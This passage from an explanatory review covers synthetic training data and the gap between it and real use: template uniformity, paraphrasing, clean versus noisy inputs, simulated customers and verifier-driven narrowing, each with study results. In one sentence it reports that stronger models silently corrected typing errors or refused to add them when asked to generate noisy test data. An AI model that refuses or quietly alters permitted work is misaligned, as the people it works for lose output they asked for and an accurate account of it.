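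The damage was narrow. The model scored 85.4% on IFEval, a general instruction-following test, before training and 85.6% after. It could also answer new questions about data that looked different from its training data. When Martin and Roger asked it whether coding agents had done anything dangerous, it showed 75% of the improvement that training directly on that task would have brought. Sticking appeared when the model was asked a new question about inputs that resembled its training data, a combination that general benchmarks rarely contain.

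Accuracy didn't change when the cyberattack question was paraphrased, or when it asked for "yes" or "no" instead of 1 or 0. The result with the new answer format is some evidence that the model had learned more than when to output a particular digit. The paraphrase result is weaker evidence, because paraphrasing doesn't change the right answer, so a model whose answers didn't depend on the question would also pass. A test can show whether a model uses its instruction only if it changes the instruction in a way that changes the right answer, as the question about French users does.

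Training afterwards on general instruction-following data largely removed both failures and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. This data includes examples whose answer depends on the instruction, which the fixed-prompt data lacked.

The order of training matters because a classification example has only one answer token for the model to learn from. In one experiment, the classification data had 3,000 answer tokens, while the instruction-following data had about 800 million. Much of the benefit of the classification training disappeared when Martin and Roger shuffled the two datasets together, but it remained when they did the classification training first.

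Parts of a prompt other than the instruction can also stay constant. For instance, leaving tool definitions out of every safety-training example could have a similar effect.

### Familiar and unfamiliar phrasing

A dataset can also be uniform without a strict template, if all its descriptions are in much the same style. In *TaskFrame*, Wang, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that plays Minecraft. Its planner, based on Qwen3.5-9B, breaks a goal such as collecting oak logs across a river into an ordered list of steps. They fine-tuned the planner on annotated video clips, and the training loss fell steadily.

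Wang and colleagues then tested the planner on 539 four-option multiple-choice questions about other recordings. The original model answered 51.2% correctly, and the fine-tuned one 39.5%. They also sorted the questions by how closely the correct steps matched the wording of the training annotations. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 70.1% to 76.1% on the quarter that matched most closely, but lowered it from 35.6% to 17.0% on the quarter that matched least.

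That is worse than guessing. On about 135 questions, a quarter of the test, the planner got about 23 right, while random guessing would get about 34. The sample is small, but the planner seems to have preferred options worded like its training data, whether or not they were correct. A held-out set of clips from the training source hadn't revealed the problem because its annotations used the same phrasing.

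Wording may not be the whole explanation. This first attempt duplicated examples from the rarer categories to balance the data, and the repetition may have caused some of the harm. The least familiar questions were also harder for the original model, although that doesn't explain why fine-tuning helped on the most familiar questions and hurt on the least familiar ones.

For the next version, Wang and colleagues dropped examples from the largest category instead of duplicating examples from the others, described each step in two styles, and paraphrased the goals. They made these changes together, and the gains they later reported come from different tests, so it is unclear how much the paraphrasing contributed.

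### Paraphrased formats

*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence for paraphrasing. Starting from 15 hand-written examples, a language model generated about 64,000 tasks, all in the same strict layout of an instruction, an input and an output. Honovich and colleagues then had a model reword each instruction in two freer ways, which expanded the set to 240,670 examples. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 language model on the tasks with and without the paraphrases and, for comparison, on 64,000 examples from the human-written collection Super-Natural Instructions.

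| Test | Human-written data | Synthetic data, one format | Synthetic data with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench Hard, original format | 10.2 | 16.0 | 28.1 |
| BIG-bench Hard, question-answer format | 29.7 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| LMentry | 34.6 | 42.0 | 50.7 |
| T0 held-out tasks | 44.0 | 45.7 | 49.0 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 54.0 | 51.9 | 49.3 |

BIG-bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult tasks, and the top two rows show results on the same tasks in different layouts. The model trained on one synthetic format scored 13.5 points lower in the original format than in the question-answer format. Adding paraphrases to the training data raised the score by 12.1 points in the original format and not at all in the question-answer format, which cut the difference to 1.3 points. The paraphrases seem to have taught the model to cope with unfamiliar layouts without making it better at the tasks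 themselves.

The difference was even larger, at 19.5 points, for the model trained on human-written data. A uniform format harms the model whoever writes the examples, but a generator easily produces one because it copies the layout of its seed examples.

However, paraphrasing lowered the score on Super-Natural Instructions, a test that uses the same layout as the unparaphrased data, by 2.6 points. A team whose inputs will always arrive in one format may be better off training on that format alone.

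None of these gains came from correcting answers, because the paraphrases reused the original inputs and outputs. Honovich and colleagues checked 200 of the original examples by hand and found only 113 fully correct. A verifier that removed every wrong answer would have left the format just as uniform.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Flaws*, report a similar problem with question-answer pairs, one of the most common kinds of synthetic data. The pairs' uniform format shifted the model's output distribution and weakened its instruction following. They treated this with a form of unlearning, further training that weakens something a model has already learned. The unlearning restored instruction following with fairly little training and without lowering benchmark scores, so it may suit a team that has already trained on uniform data and does not want to start again.

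### What rewording can't supply

Researchers in semantic parsing, which translates ordinary questions into formal queries, had met the limits of paraphrasing some years earlier. One popular method used a grammar to generate database queries, each with a stilted English version, and paid people to put the English into their own words. Herzig and Berant (2019), in *Don't paraphrase, detect!*, investigated why parsers trained this way did badly on real questions. They wrote the distribution of examples as

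p(x, z) = p(z) p(x | z)

where z is the query and x its wording. The training data can therefore differ from real use in which queries it contains, in how people word them, or in both.

The wording remained odd even after paraphrasing. A worker rewrote the grammar's "river that traverses california and that has the largest length" as "What river that traverses California has the largest length?" A real user had asked for the longest river in California.

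To measure the effect of wording alone, Herzig and Berant asked 12 graduate students to paraphrase the English that the grammar produced for the queries behind real questions. Training a parser on these paraphrases instead of the real questions lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 77.7% on GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, and from 83.4% to 73.5% on Scholar, which covers academic papers. With an older kind of word representation, the losses were 13.3 and 11.0 points. Better pretraining thus reduced the harm from odd wording, and today's models are probably less affected by it.

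The full method, in which the grammar also chose the queries, scored 61.9% on GeoQuery and 40.8% on Scholar. Wording accounts for about 9 of the 24 points lost on GeoQuery and 10 of the 43 lost on Scholar. The true share of wording may be somewhat larger, because the students probably paraphrased more carefully than the paid workers.

Much of the remaining loss came from the queries. The grammar put a negation in 55% of its GeoQuery examples, compared with 1% of real questions. Its query patterns also covered only 77% of real GeoQuery questions and 64% of real Scholar questions. The parser got 78.7% of GeoQuery questions and 65.6% of Scholar questions right when the grammar had produced their query pattern, but only 10.7% and 5.2% when it had not. All the parsers nevertheless scored above 80% on held-out data from their own training source.

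Campagna, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Genie*, found the same pattern in commands for a virtual assistant, such as posting a cat picture on Facebook. They trained a parser on 8,195 paraphrases from an earlier system with one template for each function. It correctly parsed 95% of new paraphrases of commands like those in training, 48% of paraphrases that combined functions in new ways, and about 40% of realistic commands.

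In response, they wrote many more templates, 1,119 for individual functions and 145 for combining them. They generated about 1.7 million sentences from these templates. Paid workers wrote 24,451 paraphrases of a sample of the sentences. They then compared three training sets.

| Training data | Paraphrases of new combinations | Commands people wrote from memory | Commands adapted from an automation service |
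|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences only | 48% | 53% | 51% |
| Paraphrases only | 82% | 46% | 49% |
| Both | 87% | 62% | 63% |

The middle column shows results on commands that people wrote after looking at a list of services, without referring back to it. Training on clumsy template sentences worked better than training on human paraphrases for both sets of realistic commands, probably because the template sentences covered far more combinations of functions. The paraphrase test showed the opposite, so a developer who looked only at that test would have concluded that the human paraphrases were better training data.

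A large and varied set of templates can therefore make a model more robust, especially alongside some natural wording, but gaps in the training data still reduce accuracy. On Campagna and colleagues' validation set of realistic commands, the model trained on the combined data was 77% accurate when that data contained the required program and 30% accurate when it did not.

### Would longer training have been enough?

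Some of these failures may have come from stopping training too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) took base models with no earlier instruction tuning and trained them on 20,480 maths problems. Each problem came with a long reasoning trace from Qwen3-32B and an answer that had passed an automatic check. After one epoch, Qwen3-14B was much better at maths, but its gains elsewhere were small and its IFEval score had dropped. With more training, scores on other subjects often dipped and then recovered. After eight epochs, accuracy was higher than the base model's on graduate-level science questions (63.3% against 44.1%), coding problems (55.1% against 37.5%) and IFEval (68.9% against 64.2%).

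Repetition was part of the reason. Ren and colleagues held the number of training steps at 640 and compared eight passes over 2,500 examples with one pass over the full set. The model trained on repeated examples scored 59.9% on the science questions, while the model trained in a single pass scored 46.8%. But training can also go on too long. With a high, constant learning rate, 16 epochs lowered scores on most tests, including maths.

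The dip might explain part of the *TaskFrame* result. Wang and colleagues trained the revised planner for one epoch, and if they trained the first version just as briefly, a longer run might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. But the planner writes short lists of steps, while Ren and colleagues studied long reasoning traces. During the dip, their models wrote very long answers that kept pursuing unproductive approaches, and the answers got shorter as accuracy recovered. A classifier that outputs one token cannot fail by writing long answers, so sticking probably has a different cause.

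Longer training may also account for some of the 12.1 points that paraphrases added on BIG-bench Hard. Honovich and colleagues trained for three epochs on each dataset, and the paraphrased one was nearly four times as large, so the model trained on it took nearly four times as many steps. When they compared datasets of equal size on LMentry, paraphrases still helped.

The Sokoban result is much harder to explain this way, because accuracy under the new instructions moved in the opposite direction, rising early and then collapsing. The training was not especially short either. It ran for 15 epochs on 3,981 examples in batches of 128, or about 470 steps, and models trained on varied instructions learned to use them under the same schedule. However, the answers were single moves. When Lin and colleagues trained models on worked reasoning with a fixed instruction, the models kept some ability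 to use new commands, which suggests that the kind of answer matters as well as the length of training.

Ren and colleagues also trained models on a very uniform dataset, reasoning traces from a single arithmetic game called Countdown. After eight epochs, Qwen3-14B had improved from 14.7% to 41.7% on competition maths and from 44.1% to 53.0% on the science questions. Its instruction-following score on IFEval fell from 64.2% to 61.3%, and the other two base models' scores also fell, one by 11.5 points. Training on uniform data improved performance in other subjects, but instruction following was still below its starting level after eight epochs.

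Longer training cannot explain the 2019 results on new query patterns, because repeating the grammar's examples does not expose the parser to patterns that the grammar never produces.

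## Training data cleaner than the inputs met in use

Even when a generator varies its wording and layout, its output can be cleaner than any input the model later receives. An early example involved CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites ask visitors to type to prove they are human. Le, Baydin and colleagues (2017), in *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning*, wrote programs that imitated seven CAPTCHA styles and trained a neural network on each. The programs could generate a new image for every training step, so training data was unlimited. The networks correctly read more than 90% of new synthetic images in all seven styles, but practically none of the real CAPTCHAs that Le and colleagues labelled, 500 from Wikipedia and 500 from Facebook.

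Much smaller changes, which a person would struggle to see, also caused failures. The Wikipedia network read 93.6% of ordinary synthetic images, but only 65.2% when the spacing between letters changed by one pixel and 24.0% when the images contained faint random noise.

Le and colleagues then rewrote the programs to warp the letters in many more ways, deliberately exceeding the variation in real CAPTCHAs. Networks trained on the new images read 81% of the real Wikipedia CAPTCHAs and 42% of the Facebook ones. They also handled the altered spacing and the noise. These networks were trained from scratch. Today's pretrained models are probably less fragile, but clean training data still causes them problems.

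### What noise does to training

In the first set of synthetic images, exact pixel values were as reliable a guide as the letters' overall shapes, so the network could use the pixel values as a shortcut.

A linear model shows how noise changes this. Suppose it predicts y as w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, where x<sub>1</sub> is a letter's overall shape and x<sub>2</sub> is a fine detail. In clean data both features equal y, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, and ordinary training from zero would settle on ½ each. Now add independent random noise with variance σ<sub>1</sub>² to the first feature and σ<sub>2</sub>² to the second. If the average of y² is 1, the expected squared error is

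(1 − w<sub>1</sub> − w<sub>2</sub>)² + σ<sub>1</sub>²w<sub>1</sub>² + σ<sub>2</sub>²w<sub>2</sub>²

The last two terms penalise the model for relying on noisy features. If only the detail is noisy, the error is lowest when w<sub>1</sub> = 1 and w<sub>2</sub> = 0, so the model learns to ignore the detail. The model trained on clean data, with its weights of ½, would have an error of σ<sub>2</sub>²/4 on the same noisy inputs.

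So noise has to affect the same features in training as in use. Random typing errors in synthetic support tickets could teach a classifier not to depend on exact spelling, but they wouldn't teach it to handle tickets that have no order number.

Noise in the training data also weakens the model's response to its inputs. If both features have noise with variance 1, the best weights are ⅓ each, so the model's answer to a clean input is only two-thirds of the right value. Neural networks are not linear, so these figures don't carry over exactly, but too much noise can weaken their responses in a similar way.

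### Randomising a simulator

Robotics researchers met this problem early, because a simulated robot has perfect sensors and never works in bad light. Their usual remedy is domain randomization, which means training on many randomly altered versions of the simulation in the hope that the real world will look like one more version. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, write the training loss as

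L = E<sub>ξ∼p(ξ)</sub> [ E<sub>x∼p(x|ξ)</sub> ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Here ξ stands for the simulator's settings, such as lighting and camera position, and p(ξ) is the distribution the team draws them from. The randomised inputs should include the real ones, but these don't need to appear as often as they do in reality.

*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a 2017 study in which Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to pick them up.

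A wide range of simulator settings is not always enough. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a range containing the true value helps little if the simulator almost never draws settings near it. Ranges that are too broad produce cautious robots and may not fix the failures seen in use. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, researchers working on four-legged robots in 2018 found that randomising the physics did not work on its own. They first had to simulate the motors more accurately, then randomise only what they were still unsure about.

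Jin and colleagues compared kinds of randomization in more than 10,000 trials on real two-armed robots. Varying the table height and camera position helped more than varying backgrounds and lighting. More realistic graphics and physics also helped, though with diminishing returns, so a team can combine realism with randomization.

### Speech that is too clear

Speech recognition provides some of the clearest evidence on the effects of clean training data, because researchers can make a recording messier without changing the words. In *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?*, Labrak, Sanchez-Cortes and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-TTS, a speech generator, to produce synthetic versions of the utterances in about 54 hours of real telephone calls between bank customers and agents. They instructed it to speak naturally and articulate clearly.

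The generator followed its instructions. The synthetic speech scored 4.36 on UTMOS, an automatic measure that predicts how natural listeners would find a recording, while the real calls scored 2.08. The synthetic voices were also more varied than the real ones, so a lack of variety in voices was not the problem.

Labrak and colleagues then added echo to the synthetic speech, using acoustic measurements from real rooms. Its naturalness score fell to 1.34, well below the real calls' score. They trained a recogniser on all the real speech plus different amounts of synthetic speech and measured its word error rate on real calls.

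| Share of the synthetic set added | Word error, no echo | Word error, with echo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.68% | |
| 10% | 8.73% | 8.43% |
| 25% | 8.88% | 8.28% |
| 50% | 8.62% | 8.54% |
| 75% | 8.56% | 8.23% |
| 100% | 8.74% | 8.01% |

Clean synthetic speech made almost no difference, while every amount of echoing speech reduced the error.

The improvements are small, and Labrak and colleagues used a single random seed throughout. They also report two error rates, 10.08% and 9.38%, for what appears to be the same half-and-half mixture of real and clean synthetic speech. That difference is slightly larger than the best improvement in the table, so no single figure is very reliable. The direction of the effect is much more certain, because the version with echo had the lower error in all 18 mixtures of real and synthetic speech in their main experiments.

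Other alterations had mixed effects. In the half-and-half mixture, speeding up the synthetic speech by a fifth raised the error from 9.38% to 9.53%. Speeding it up and also removing the higher frequencies lowered the error to 8.68%, matching the error from training on all the real speech. Adding echo to that version raised the error to 8.82%, perhaps because echo and removing high frequencies hide some of the same details.

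Labrak and colleagues looked inside the network to try to predict which alterations would help. Their analysis identified speeding up the audio as one of the best ways to make real and synthetic speech harder to tell apart, but speeding it up did not help on its own. Making synthetic data harder to tell from real data therefore does not guarantee a better model.

### Synthetic speech is also an easier test

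A low error rate on synthetic speech does not show that training caused the gap between synthetic and real results. The children's speech recogniser that did much better on synthetic voices than on real ones began as Whisper-small, a general-purpose recogniser. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* also reports results for Whisper-small before any extra training and for versions trained on other data. All the tests here used children telling stories about pictures.

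| Extra training data | Word error, synthetic voices | Word error, real children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 19.8% | 12.1 points |
| Synthetic stories | 2.1% | 16.4% | 14.3 points |
| Real stories | 4.4% | 8.8% | 4.4 points |
| Synthetic science lessons | 5.7% | 26.5% | 20.8 points |

Most of the 14.3-point gap between synthetic and real children existed before training, because synthetic children are easier to understand. Training on synthetic stories helped with real children but helped more with synthetic ones, which widened the gap by 2.2 points. Training on real stories cut the gap to 4.4 points.

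The last row is more worrying for a team that has only synthetic tests. Training on synthetic science lessons reduced the recogniser's error on synthetic voices from 7.7% to 5.7%, but raised its error on real children from 19.8% to 26.5%. Much of the harm probably came from the change of subject matter, since training on the same synthetic voices reading the stories produced an error of 17.7%.

The researchers deleted "um", "uh" and "hmm" from the scripts so that the generator would not read out scripted hesitations. This made the scripts cleaner than the speech of real children, who hesitate a lot. The researchers did not compare scripts with and without these words, so it is unknown how much the missing hesitations contributed to the gap.

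### When the output should be clean

Echo helped the bank's recogniser because it was part of the input, while the correct transcript stayed the same. For a text-to-speech model, however, the recording is the output it learns to imitate, so a model trained on recordings with echo learns to produce echo.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training Text-to-Speech Model with Purely Synthetic Data* by training Matcha-TTS, a small text-to-speech model, on synthetic recordings with different amounts of background noise. Quality fell as noise increased, especially once the speech was less than 30 decibels louder than the noise. At the noise levels they examined most closely, the harm became negligible only when at most 0.1% of the recordings were noisy. Echo in the recordings was also harmful.

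They also compared training on synthetic recordings with training on about 100 hours of real audiobook speech. To test each trained model, they ran its output through a speech recogniser and counted the wrong words in the transcript. The error rate was 4.4% after training on real speech and 3.5% after training on speech generated by XTTS-v2. On a second test, the rates were 3.6% and 3.4%.

Lower background noise may partly explain why the synthetic data did better, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, but it can't be the whole explanation. Speech from another generator, CosyVoice2, scored higher than XTTS-v2's for both clarity and naturalness, yet training on it gave an error of 5.0%, worse than training on real speech. Training on speech from a third generator, ChatTTS, which specialises in conversational speech, gave an error of 9.0%.

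### Program code: failed transfer or a harder problem?

Synthetic programs can be too clean because they contain little besides the flaw they illustrate. The US National Security Agency developed the Juliet test suite to evaluate bug-finding tools. The suite contains many short C, C++ and Java programs, each with a vulnerable and a safe version, and covers more than a hundred types of flaw. *GraftyVul* (2026) describes such datasets as easy to make very large but less diverse and realistic than real code.

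*When Machine Learning Meets Vulnerability Discovery* (Arasteh and Hauser, 2025) tested two Juliet-trained detectors on 24 vulnerable functions from Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. Bin2vec, which analyzes a whole function at once, found 2 of the flaws, while BinHunter, which analyzes only the parts likely to matter, found 17.

The likely reason is that almost everything in Juliet's short functions bears on the flaw, whereas a real flaw may occupy a few lines of a long function. BinHunter removes unrelated code from the real input, so its training data doesn't need added noise. This remedy depends on being able to tell which code is unrelated. The test also covered only 24 flaws and didn't count false alarms, so a detector that flagged every function would have found them all.

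Bin2vec's apparent failure to transfer may partly reflect that real code is harder to check, whatever the training data. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) provide evidence of this in *Learning to map source code to software vulnerability using code-as-a-graph*. They trained and tested a separate model on each of three datasets, so no model had to transfer from one dataset to another. They measured F1, which combines the share of flaws a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

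| Dataset | Source | Vulnerable functions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | Simple generated programs | About 50% | 0.99 |
| Juliet | Synthetic test programs | About 25% | 0.87 |
| Draper | Mostly real projects | About 10% | 0.5 |

The fall from 0.87 to 0.5 can't come from failed transfer. Some of it comes from the metric, because F1 tends to drop when flaws are rarer. A detector that finds 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of safe functions would score 0.90, 0.82 and 0.64 on these three datasets, with the same error rates on each. Draper's labels also began as the output of automatic bug-finding tools, so some apparent mistakes may be correct answers.

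*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) tested a group of detectors, not all of them trained on Juliet, on real-world code before and after retraining. Without retraining, their F1 fell by about 73% on average. After retraining on real code, it was still about 54% below the originally reported results. Failed transfer was therefore a real problem, but retraining on real code recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

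Detectors trained on real code can also fail on code from elsewhere. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025), a detector trained on BigVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities, scored 0.776 on held-out BigVul code but 0.519 on an independent, hand-checked test. In the same study, adding synthetic examples to another collection, Titanvul, raised a detector's score on the independent test from 0.767 to 0.874. The generator imitated the way developers work, so each flaw had realistic surroundings. It also concentrated on rare types of flaw, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from realism and how much from better coverage.

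### Agents and their cooperative customers

Developers often train and test customer-service agents by having a language model play the customer. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 language models in that role. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

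The simulated customers were easier to deal with than people. Of the messages GPT-4o wrote as a customer, 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of those written by people, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0%. The simulated customers also tended to give all the details at the start, and when something went wrong they usually tried another approach instead of complaining.

Telling GPT-5-mini how real customers behave did not fix this. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale, where groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The people in the study were playing a role, and a customer who has really lost a flight may be less patient than they were. The study looked at testing, not training, but an agent trained with these simulated customers would presumably get little practice with vague or angry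 ones.

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes NoisyAgent, a method for training agents on noisy inputs. A language model makes some simulated customers vague, inconsistent or long-winded. It also alters some results from the agent's software tools, so that they leave out information or contain an error message, false information or a lot of irrelevant text. The customer's underlying goal stays the same, so that the noise doesn't make the task impossible or change what counts as success.

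The agent attempts each task 64 times and learns from which attempts succeed. At first all the attempts are clean. Training then compares the success rates:

Δ = success rate on clean attempts − success rate on noisy attempts

When Δ is below 0.05, training makes the noise harder and more common, up to half the attempts. It also scores each attempt only against others of the same kind, clean or noisy, so an agent doesn't lose credit just for being given a difficult customer.

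Chen and colleagues compared NoisyAgent with the same reinforcement learning without noise, testing two models in six service areas. On average, NoisyAgent raised Qwen3-8B's success rate by 3.8 percentage points on noisy tasks and 1.3 points on clean ones. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the gains were 4.7 and 1.8 points.

The amount of noise mattered a great deal, as the results for Qwen3-8B on food-delivery tasks show.

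| Training | Success on noisy tasks | Success on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Noise in some attempts, at a fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Noise in some attempts, gradually harder | 21.50% | 22.25% |

Putting noise in every attempt removed most of the benefit of training. On noisy tasks, it was worse than using no noise.

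The noisy tests favour NoisyAgent somewhat. Some of the NoisyAgent researchers also built the benchmark, which divides noise into user noise and tool noise as the training does. The customers in the tests were simulated too, so the gain with real customers could be smaller.

### Noise the model has not practised on

A better test of robustness uses a kind of noise missing from training. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 22 kinds of noise, each based on a documented failure, such as two tools with the same name. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on examples with typing errors, duplicate tools or misleading descriptions, but never on tools that returned an error when called. The training still recovered about 27% of the performance lost to such errors, which suggests that the model had become more likely to try again.

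In this experiment, altering every training example did no visible harm. Accuracy on clean tasks was 64.3%, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on clean examples, although a test of 199 tasks can't detect small differences. Altering every example may have worked better here than in NoisyAgent because these examples were fixed prompts, whereas noise in a live conversation can disrupt every later step.

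The benchmark also suggests which kinds of noise are worth adding. Across 21 models, typing errors and rewording reduced accuracy by less than 5%, while errors from tools reduced it by roughly 30% and misleading information about tools by roughly 40%. A team that adds only typing errors to its synthetic data may be preparing the model for the noise that matters least. The researchers also found that stronger models tended to correct the typing errors silently or refuse to add them, so they used the older GPT-4o-mini.

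Some differences between training and use, such as a change of language, are unlike random noise. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) recommend domain randomization for agents, but they also report that when requests changed from English to Chinese, the share of incorrect tool calls rose from 13.5% to 28.5% for GPT-5 and from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, then filled in its fields in Chinese when the software expected English. Adding random errors to English training prompts would be unlikely to fix this.

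### When scripted changes made a model worse

Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, tried domain randomization on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model that finds the right place to click in a screenshot. They wrote scripts that restyled web pages, shrank the text or zoomed out to 70%, and trained the model on the altered pages. None of the training sets improved its accuracy on average, and 25,000 examples did more harm than 6,500. On pages zoomed out to 70%, with instructions that simply named the target, accuracy fell from 85.3% before training to 77.2% after training on the larger set, even though that set included pages zoomed out the same way.

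Training on 25,000 examples from existing collections of real data also made the model worse, so Wang and colleagues mainly suspect the training method. They used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small number of additional parameters, here equal to 0.042% of the total. But the synthetic data did more damage on the kinds of altered page it contained, while real data lowered accuracy by similar amounts on all kinds of page. The model may have learned quirks of the scripts instead of learning to ignore the changes.

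LoRA does not always prevent a model from benefiting from noise. Labrak and colleagues also used it, with somewhat more capacity, and their recogniser improved. But their recogniser had trained on only about 38 hours of transcribed calls, while UI-TARS had already learned from roughly 50 billion tokens of data about using screens, so UI-TARS had less room to improve and more existing skill to lose.

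The filtering could also have contributed. Wang and colleagues used a larger model to select the synthetic examples, and this may have removed many of the pages where the scripted changes made the target hardest to find.

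## How selection by a verifier narrows the data

Any verifier, including the one used for *GUI-Perturbed*, changes the mix of examples in a dataset if it accepts some kinds more often than others, even if every example it keeps is good.

Suppose the generator writes an example x with probability p(x) and the verifier accepts it with probability a(x). Among the examples the verifier keeps, x has the probability

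p′(x) = p(x)a(x) / Σ<sub>z</sub> p(z)a(z)

The sum runs over everything the generator might write. It equals the overall acceptance rate, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A verifier changes the mix of examples only if it accepts some kinds at higher rates than others. One that accepts 40% of every kind discards most of the data but leaves each kind's share the same.

Suppose a generator writes only correct solutions to programming problems, 70% in a common style and 30% in an unusual one, such as recursion where most programmers would write a loop. The verifier accepts 95% of the common solutions and 40% of the unusual ones, perhaps because it is a model that gives low scores to unfamiliar code. Out of 1,000 solutions, it keeps 665 common and 120 unusual ones, so the unusual share falls from 30% to 15.3%.

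If the team trains a model on these 785 solutions and the model copies their mix exactly, the next round starts with 15.3% unusual solutions. Each round multiplies the odds of an unusual solution by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42.

| Round | Unusual share before filtering | Solutions accepted | Unusual share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 78.5% | 15.3% |
| 2 | 15.3% | 86.6% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 91.1% | 3.1% |

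A team that saw the acceptance rate rise from 78.5% to 91.1% would probably think the generator was improving, although every solution was correct from the start. Meanwhile, the model gets less and less practice with recursive code, which some of its users will certainly write.

Real verifiers can have acceptance rates this uneven. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning. In one, four configurations of widely used maths verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. In another, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and had usually been rejected for differences in language, formatting or notation. In a third, a verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest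 quarter.

### Selection during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained generates its own training data. It attempts each task several times, the verifier scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely, so selection happens after every batch.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread. It considers GRPO, a common training method that compares each attempt with others at the same task. In each batch, a behaviour's weight, on a log scale, changes by

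Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how far their rewards lie above the group average, in standard deviations, and κη is a constant set by the training recipe. Using both the starting share and the reward advantage gave more accurate predictions than using the starting share alone. A rare behaviour spreads slowly even if it earns high rewards, because few attempts show it.

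Training can also narrow a model's answers when the verifier treats two styles alike, as Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, explain. Suppose a model has separate parameters for each of N prompts, and two equally rewarded answers to one prompt have probabilities π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub>. Under simple gradient training, their ratio changes at the rate

d/dt log(π<sub>1</sub>/π<sub>2</sub>) = (π<sub>1</sub> − π<sub>2</sub>)(1 − V) / N

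where V is the share of attempts at that prompt that the verifier accepts. As long as some attempts still fail, the more common answer gains on the less common one. Developers can add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the exact optimum of reward minus penalty, equally rewarded answers keep their original odds, but many training runs use little or no penalty.

### When verification prevents collapse

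Verification is still useful. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe a matrix. The model's top answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of test matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate in only 19.2%. The model needed outside help to identify many of the accurate answers it produced.

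Feng and colleagues then worked out how good that help must be when each input has one of two labels. Let p be the fraction of synthetic labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a correctly labelled example, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrongly labelled one. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones among the kept examples when (1 − p)φ > pψ, which is the same as

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

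With unlimited data and certain assumptions about the inputs, a simple classifier trained on the kept examples reaches 100% accuracy below this breakdown point and 0% above it.

Under this rule, even a weak verifier can be good enough. One that keeps only 40% of correct examples and 10% of wrong ones has a breakdown point of 80%, so it can make up for a generator that is wrong three times out of four. But the theory assumes that each input has only one right label, so there are no unusual correct answers to lose. Rejecting correct examples only reduces the amount of data, which the theory assumes is unlimited. When a problem has many right solutions, rejecting 60% of one kind of correct solution changes what the model learns to write.

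A stronger model is not automatically a better verifier, because only the ratio of ψ to φ on a particular generator's output matters. When Llama-2 generated news summaries, Feng and colleagues trained a better model on the summaries selected by Llama-2 than on those selected by the newer Llama-3.

### Where repeated selection leads

A verifier with mistaken beliefs can help at first and do harm later. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied this with linear regression, where a model estimates the coefficients θ\* that relate inputs x to outputs y. The verifier has its own estimate θ<sub>c</sub>, and it accepts a synthetic data point if

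|y − x<sup>⊤</sup>θ<sub>c</sub>| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ<sub>c</sub>

The verifier keeps a point only if it lies close enough to where the verifier expects it. A smaller r makes the verifier stricter, and σ<sub>c</sub> allows for ordinary noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ<sub>c</sub> and θ\*.

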